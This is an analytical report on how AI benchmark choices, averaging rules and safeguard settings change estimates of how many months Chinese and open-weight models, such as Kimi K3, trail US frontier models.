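Some benchmarks give a model several attempts at each task and count the best one, while others average the attempts or take the most common answer. Suppose the leader's model succeeds on 70% of attempts and the follower's on 50%. If every task is equally hard and attempts are independent, counting the best of five raises the scores to 99.8% and 96.9%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to about 3. But if the follower's model always solves the same half of the tasks and never the others, its score stays at 50%, and real models fall between these two cases.

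Extra attempts distort time-to-match most when the leader's old model and the follower's new one are tested under different rules. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that OpenAI's majority-vote results on AIME, a mathematics contest, used the most common of 64 answers for o1 but the most common of only eight for o3. If an analyst compares o1's majority-vote score with a follower's single-attempt score, OpenAI appears to have reached that level earlier than it did, and the measured lag is too long. The lag is too short if only the follower gets extra attempts. Voting works best on tests with one short answer per question, such as mathematics contests, because identical answers are easy to count.

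Changing the number of attempts averaged into a score is less harmful. Anthropic has switched between five and ten attempts for GPQA, which affects how noisy the score is but doesn't raise the score on average.

### Safeguards

Closed models often come with separate filters that block dangerous requests, which can lower the models' scores on hacking and biology tests. CAISI had these filters turned off for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 when it measured capability, but it did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models. GLM-5.2 has no separate filter when someone downloads and runs it.

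Leaving the filters on would make the follower's lag on cyber tasks look shorter, or even make the follower appear to be ahead. A closed model can't finish an exploit if a filter stops it partway, however capable it is. GLM-5.2, by contrast, never refused to continue in a separate test on ten exploit-building tasks. The filters should make little difference on school mathematics or ordinary programming.

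Whether to turn the filters off depends on the purpose of the comparison. Testing without filters shows how far behind the follower's technology is, while testing with them shows how the follower's model compares with what an ordinary customer can get from the leader. For a would-be attacker with no special access, an open-weight model could be more useful than the leader's filtered model, even if it trails by months in capability.

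### Faulty benchmarks

Some benchmarks contain mistakes that affect every model. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that about 5% of benchmarks could have serious flaws, including wrong answer keys and marking programs that reject correct answers because of their format. Stanford researchers flagged suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, and 84% of those questions were faulty. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Elliot Stewart announced Benchmark Reviews, a project that rates benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge.

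According to LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures*, OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-Bench Verified no longer measured frontier coding ability and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after an automated check flagged 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 730 tasks as defective.

Faulty tasks can widen the gap in scores without changing the lag. DeepSeek reported 55.4% for V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro and 57.3% for Opus 4.6. If no model can pass the 200 flagged tasks, their scores on the rest are about 76% and 79%. The gap grows from 1.9 points to 2.6, but Anthropic's older scores rise in the same proportion, so the date when Anthropic first matched V4 Pro stays the same. The lag does change if one developer's model can pass faulty tasks that others can't, for example because it memorized a project's published fix in training. That would shorten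 the lag if only the follower's model had memorized the fix, and lengthen it if only the leader's had.

Poor record-keeping is a more common problem. LayerLens cites an audit of about 102,000 published results in which 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce the test. It also found that three organizations' scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Depending on which score an analyst used, the same follower could appear to have passed GPT-5 or to be many months behind it.

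## How the choice of index and averaging rule changes the lag

Analysts who accept the same test scores can still publish different lags if they choose different indexes or averaging rules. For example, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and estimates that month of its lag behind the US frontier ranged from a few weeks to half a year.

### Kimi K3 on two indices

Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and level for practical purposes with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before Kimi K3, and Fable 5 came out 37 days before it, so scaling01 put the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score of 155.5 gives the lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months mentioned earlier, which is more than three times as long.

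The ECI estimate is the rougher of the two. scaling01 calculated it from early results, and its 90% interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's May scores, US models first reached those two levels in December 2025 and April 2026, so the lag could be from 2.8 to 7.1 months. Even 2.8 months is longer than the lag on the Artificial Analysis index.

Part of the difference comes from Kimi K3's particular strengths. scaling01 used the relationship between the two indices across many models to predict an ECI of 158.3 from Kimi K3's Artificial Analysis score. With that ECI, Kimi K3's lag would have been under three months. The ECI calculated from its test results was nearly three points lower, which added roughly two months. But the prediction had a wide 80% interval, from 154.5 to 162.0, so the shortfall could be chance.

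The two scores also used very different tests. By scaling01's count, agentic work and short coding tasks made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. The preliminary ECI used mostly short-answer tests, such as GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and Epoch AI's chess puzzles.

Forecasts depend on the index too. If the trends scaling01 fitted continue, Chinese models would overtake US ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. A forecast lag also depends on whose trend the analyst extends. scaling01 forecasts that matching Mythos Preview, which has an estimated ECI of 161, will take 11 months, based on the trend for all leading Chinese models. The trend for Moonshot AI alone reaches that level after 8.6 months (90% interval 7.1 to 10.6).

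An analyst also has to use the same version of the index throughout. Moonshot AI's previous flagship, Kimi K2.6, scored 54 in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published in April, but only 44 on the version on which Kimi K3 scored 57. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February, had 57 in the April scores. Matching Kimi K3's score to that one would give a lag of nearly five months instead of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

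### Kimi K3 on single tests

The lag varies even more across individual benchmarks. The table shows Kimi K3's lag behind all US models, using whichever published result best establishes the date.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | US result for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | 1,679 | Fable 5: 1,631 | none |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 1,547 | Fable 5 higher, Opus 4.8 lower | 1.2–1.6 months |
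| Artificial Analysis index | 57 | Fable 5 higher, Opus 4.8 lower | 1.2–1.6 months |
| ExploitBench | 32% | Mythos Preview: 57% | at least 3.3 months |
| Preliminary ECI | 155.5 | GPT-5.4 Pro higher, GPT-5.3-Codex lower | 4.4–5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | below GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro, released December 2025 | at least 7 months |

The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of FrontierMath's hardest tier, on which some OpenAI and Anthropic models score close to 90%. UK AISI and CAISI also ran Kimi K3 on the 32-step simulated network attack, where it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven, so the models differ there largely in how reliably they finish.

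### Moonshot AI's 35 results

Moonshot AI's launch page, *Kimi K3* (2026), makes the model look closer to the frontier than most of these measures do. Of the 35 results it lists, scaling01 counted 30 on which Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Fable 5. The breakdown below sorts those wins by Moonshot AI's own categories.

| Category | Results | Beat Opus 4.8 | Beat GPT-5.6 Sol | Beat Fable 5 |
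|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agentic | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

The counts give rough lags behind Anthropic. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 results, so on those it had no lag behind the Anthropic models in the table, and it tied on one more. On 17 it fell between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which means a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the other five it trailed Opus 4.8, so the lag was longer than 1.6 months. The median lag is therefore 1.2 to 1.6 months, the same as on the Artificial Analysis index.

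Kimi K3 did worst in reasoning and knowledge, the smallest category. Vision has four times as many results, so a simple count of wins favours a model that is good with images. scaling01 also points out that the list has no tests on cybersecurity or very long documents, and no serious mathematics. Kimi K3's longest known lags are in mathematics and cybersecurity.

Other features of the list matter less. Five tests appear twice, with and without tools, and three are Moonshot AI's own. Without those three, Kimi K3 would beat Fable 5 on 10 of 32 tests instead of 12 of 35. Moonshot AI ran Kimi K3 in its own coding product for many of the coding tests, but on DeepSWE a plain scaffold gave almost the same score (67.3% against 67.5%). Some wins are very narrow, however. On BrowseComp, a web research test, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 91.2% to 90.4% using a method that condenses long sessions, and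 tied it at 90.4% without that method.

On its page, Moonshot AI ranks Kimi K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and mentions a noticeable gap in user experience.

### Had China caught up?

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank in Washington, did make that claim in a report published two days after the launch, titled *China has caught up in frontier AI*. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quotes him as writing that the gap, usually put at six to eight months, had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

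He was right on the Artificial Analysis index, where the lag is 37 to 49 days, or five to seven weeks. Kimi K3's result on AA-Briefcase, a private test, also supports him. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks the model second on that test, behind Fable 5.

Others argue that Kimi K3 was roughly what anyone should have expected. thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that the model's unofficial ECI lies exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If so, the launch did not shorten China's lag on that index. thezvi also thinks that Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice, and that after correcting for this it may be about as good as its size suggests. scaling01 concluded from the ECI that Chinese models had not caught up and were not on course to.

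The same disagreement existed before Kimi K3. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) contrasted two assessments of the US lead. Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it, while David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed it was six to nine months.

Kimi K3's results support a narrower claim than Fedasiuk's title. The lag was a matter of weeks for office work and much everyday coding, but at least seven months for research-level mathematics. A model that far behind in a major field has not caught up with the frontier in general. The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* quotes Fedasiuk as saying that, if Chinese models keep improving, the race will be about "deploying frontier capability not building it". That argument depends on parity only in the work customers pay for, where his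 evidence is strongest.

According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Kimi K3's successor matched a US model within 93 days on one new index but was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. The first figure is a length of time and the second is a difference in scores, so both could describe the same gap.

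### Eight points and four months

Even a single index can give two different lags. Epoch AI reported that open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, from January to May 2026. The frontier would have to rise 24 points a year to gain 8 points in four months. Epoch AI measured a rise of 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months.

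On a chart of ECI over time, the gap in points is the vertical distance between the open and closed frontiers on a given day, and the gap in months is the horizontal distance from the open model back to the closed frontier. Epoch AI averages both gaps over every day in the period. It applies its lenient 5% rule for ties only when it measures months, and calculates the gap in points from its best estimates.

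In Epoch AI's scores for 1 May, the best open model was Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 and the best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4.

- The vertical gap was 7.8 points, or 6.6 months at the average pace.
- By best estimates, the closed frontier passed Kimi K2.6 when Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so the horizontal gap was 5.4 months.
- Gemini 3 Pro and the two GPT-5.2 models that followed it were at most 2.6 points above Kimi K2.6. If all three count as ties, the closed frontier did not clearly pass Kimi K2.6 until OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February, and the gap was 2.8 months.

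The first two results differ because the frontier rose faster than average over those months. The third is shorter only because of the rule for ties. Over the whole period, the average lag is six months using best estimates, instead of four, which accounts for most of the mismatch.

The generous rule is reasonable because using best estimates alone makes the lag too sensitive to small differences in score. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April with an ECI of 149.94, just below the 150 of GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On best estimates, GLM-5.1 had not matched GPT-5, so its lag was eight months. With another 0.06 points it would have matched GPT-5, and the lag would have been counted from the next advance in the US frontier, making it up to three months shorter. The uncertainty in GLM-5.1's score is several points, so lags measured this way would mostly reflect noise. But the 5% threshold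 tends to understate the lag, because it counts a model as level even when it is probably weaker.

A new release can also widen the gap in points without changing the lag in months. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, the gap in points grew from 6.1 to 7.8. The backward-looking lag stayed the same, because a stronger new model doesn't change when the frontier first passed Kimi K2.6. The same distinction applies to scaling01's argument that Kimi K3 looked close only because US companies were holding back stronger models. Releasing those models on the day Kimi K3 launched would have widened the gap in points but left Kimi K3's backward-looking lag unchanged.

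Epoch AI reported a similar mismatch in October 2025, with average gaps of 3.5 months and 7 points since January 2023. It averaged that time gap over ECI levels instead of days. When an open developer releases nothing for months, the daily average keeps rising, but an average over levels counts each level once. Epoch AI describes the 2026 gap as slightly larger than the earlier one, but the half-month difference between 3.5 and four months could easily come from the change of method.

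### Why percentage gaps mislead

News reports often express the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported that the best US model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, based on a difference of 39 points in Arena ratings. Under Arena's formula, a 39-point lead means winning

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 56%

of votes. The percentage itself means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. A gap of 39 points is 2.7% of a rating of about 1,450. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, all the predicted votes would stay the same but the gap would fall to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would be almost 9%.

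The 39-point national gap in the AI Index also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months. If the leader's rating had been rising by ten points a month, the lag would be about four months, and at three points a month it would be 13. The AI Index nevertheless had a large influence on the debate. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) cites it among reports that China appears to be erasing the US lead. For comparison, Kimi K3 led Fable 5 in front-end coding by 48 points, or a 57% share of votes, which is more than the national gap.

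Percentages of test scores have a real zero, but they don't convert reliably to months either. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put Chinese models 6% behind US ones in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record.

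The same gap in points can represent very different lags. A six-point gap equals about one month of frontier progress at scores around 50% on ARC-AGI, but more than seven months at scores around 90% on WeirdML.

A percentage gap can also shrink while the lag stays the same. Suppose a follower is always six months, or 7 ECI points, behind on a test with WeirdML's slope. When the leader scores 57%, the follower scores 43%, a gap of 14 points. By the time the leader scores 95%, the follower scores almost 92%, and the gap has shrunk to a little over three points. We would therefore expect an ageing set of tests to produce a series of record-low gaps even if the follower stayed six months behind. Bloomberg Intelligence may have found real progress, but we can't establish that from the percentages.

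### Combining lags from several fields

Suppose an analyst has reliable lags for several fields and wants a single figure. Suppose also that the leader's score in each field has risen steadily.

| Field | Follower's lag | Leader's gain per month | Gap in scores now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web design | 0 months | 1 point | 0 points |
| Science questions | 1 month | 1 point | 1 point |
| Office work | 2 months | 2 points | 4 points |
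| Software repair | 6 months | 2 points | 12 points |
| Hacking | 9 months | 4 points | 36 points |

Five reasonable rules give answers from two months to nine.

| Rule | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median lag | 2 months | How far behind is the follower in a typical field? |
| Weighted mean, for a buyer with 70% office work, 20% software and 10% science | 2.7 months | How far behind is it in the work this buyer needs? |
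| Mean lag | 3.6 months | How far behind is it on average, if every field matters equally? |
| Average the scores, then convert to months | 5.3 months | How long ago was the leader's average score equal to the follower's now? |
| Longest lag | 9 months | How old is the newest leading model that the follower matches in everything? |

As on the mixed benchmarks described earlier, averaging scores first gives more weight to fields where the leader improves fastest, in this case hacking. The average gap is 10.6 points and the leader gains an average of two points a month, so the lag is 5.3 months. If the leader had improved fastest in web design instead, the lag would have been shorter than the mean of the lags in each field. The Artificial Analysis index averages scores first.

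The median is a robust measure of general parity, but it can hide a serious weakness. In the example, the hacking lag could grow from nine months to two years without changing the median. This robustness helps when a lag is known only to exceed some figure, as with Kimi K3 in mathematics. The median can often still be calculated when one of the lags is "at least seven months", but the mean can't.

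The median is easier to manipulate by changing the list of fields. Splitting science questions into physics, chemistry and biology, each with a lag of one month, lowers the median from two months to one and the mean from 3.6 to 2.9, but leaves the longest lag at nine. The mean also depends on how a follower's lead is counted. If the follower were three months ahead in web design, entering that as minus three would lower the mean to three months, while entering zero would leave it at 3.6. The choice depends on whether strength in one field should make up for weakness in another.

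A buyer should use a weighted mean or test the models on its own work. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two suppliers, so a published average with equal weights is of limited use to a company that needs mostly one kind of work.

A security agency wants to know how much warning it will have before a dangerous ability becomes widely available, so lags in office work or web design should not count. Using the longest lag may be the most dangerous choice, even though it looks cautious, because it could lead the agency to expect more warning than it will get. Suppose a follower trails by four months in finding software flaws and by nine in exploiting them. The warning time is nine months if attackers need the model for both skills, but only four if they can do serious harm with the flaws alone, perhaps because they already know how to exploit them.

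Warning time also concerns the future, and it starts to run out when the leader gains the ability. scaling01's country trend gives 11 months for matching Mythos Preview, and more than three of those had passed by the time Kimi K3 appeared. AISI's range of four to seven months for open-weight models in cyber describes past lags, so an agency that plans with it has to assume that followers will keep up their recent pace.

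### A single figure, a range or a profile

A single figure is best for following change over time. If an analyst fixes the tests and the averaging rule in advance, a fall from eight months to six is informative even if neither number is the "true" lag. Fixing the rule also makes it harder to choose a convenient answer. Moonshot AI had an obvious interest in its choice of 35 results, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* observes that many prominent commentators have incentives to play down the best open models. But people also use a single figure for questions it is unsuited to. For example, a reader told that Kimi K3 was six weeks behind would badly misjudge its mathematics.

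A range makes that mistake less likely if the analyst says what it covers. The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months that scaling01 gives for Kimi K3 is the interval between two US releases. The 2.8 to 7.1 months calculated above comes from uncertainty in Kimi K3's ECI. The spread from no lag to at least seven months comes from differences between tests. More questions would narrow the second range, but more benchmarks can only widen the third or leave it unchanged, because a new test can't remove an old extreme. A wide range across tests is therefore not a sign of poor measurement.

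A profile gives a lag for each field, so readers can choose the ones they need. Only a profile would have given a web designer, a mathematician and a security agency the information each wanted about Kimi K3. Each lag is less precise than one from the whole index, because each field has fewer tests. Kimi K3's overall cyber estimate, for instance, rested on a single benchmark. Advocates can also quote whichever lag suits them, and a developer that draws up its own profile can leave out its worst fields, as Moonshot AI did in its list.

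For a model as uneven as Kimi K3, a report should first give the lag in each field, with the fields chosen by someone other than the developer. A single figure is still useful alongside these lags for tracking the trend, if the report states the index, the version and the rule for ties. For a follower whose lags are all between four and six months, the single figure would be enough.
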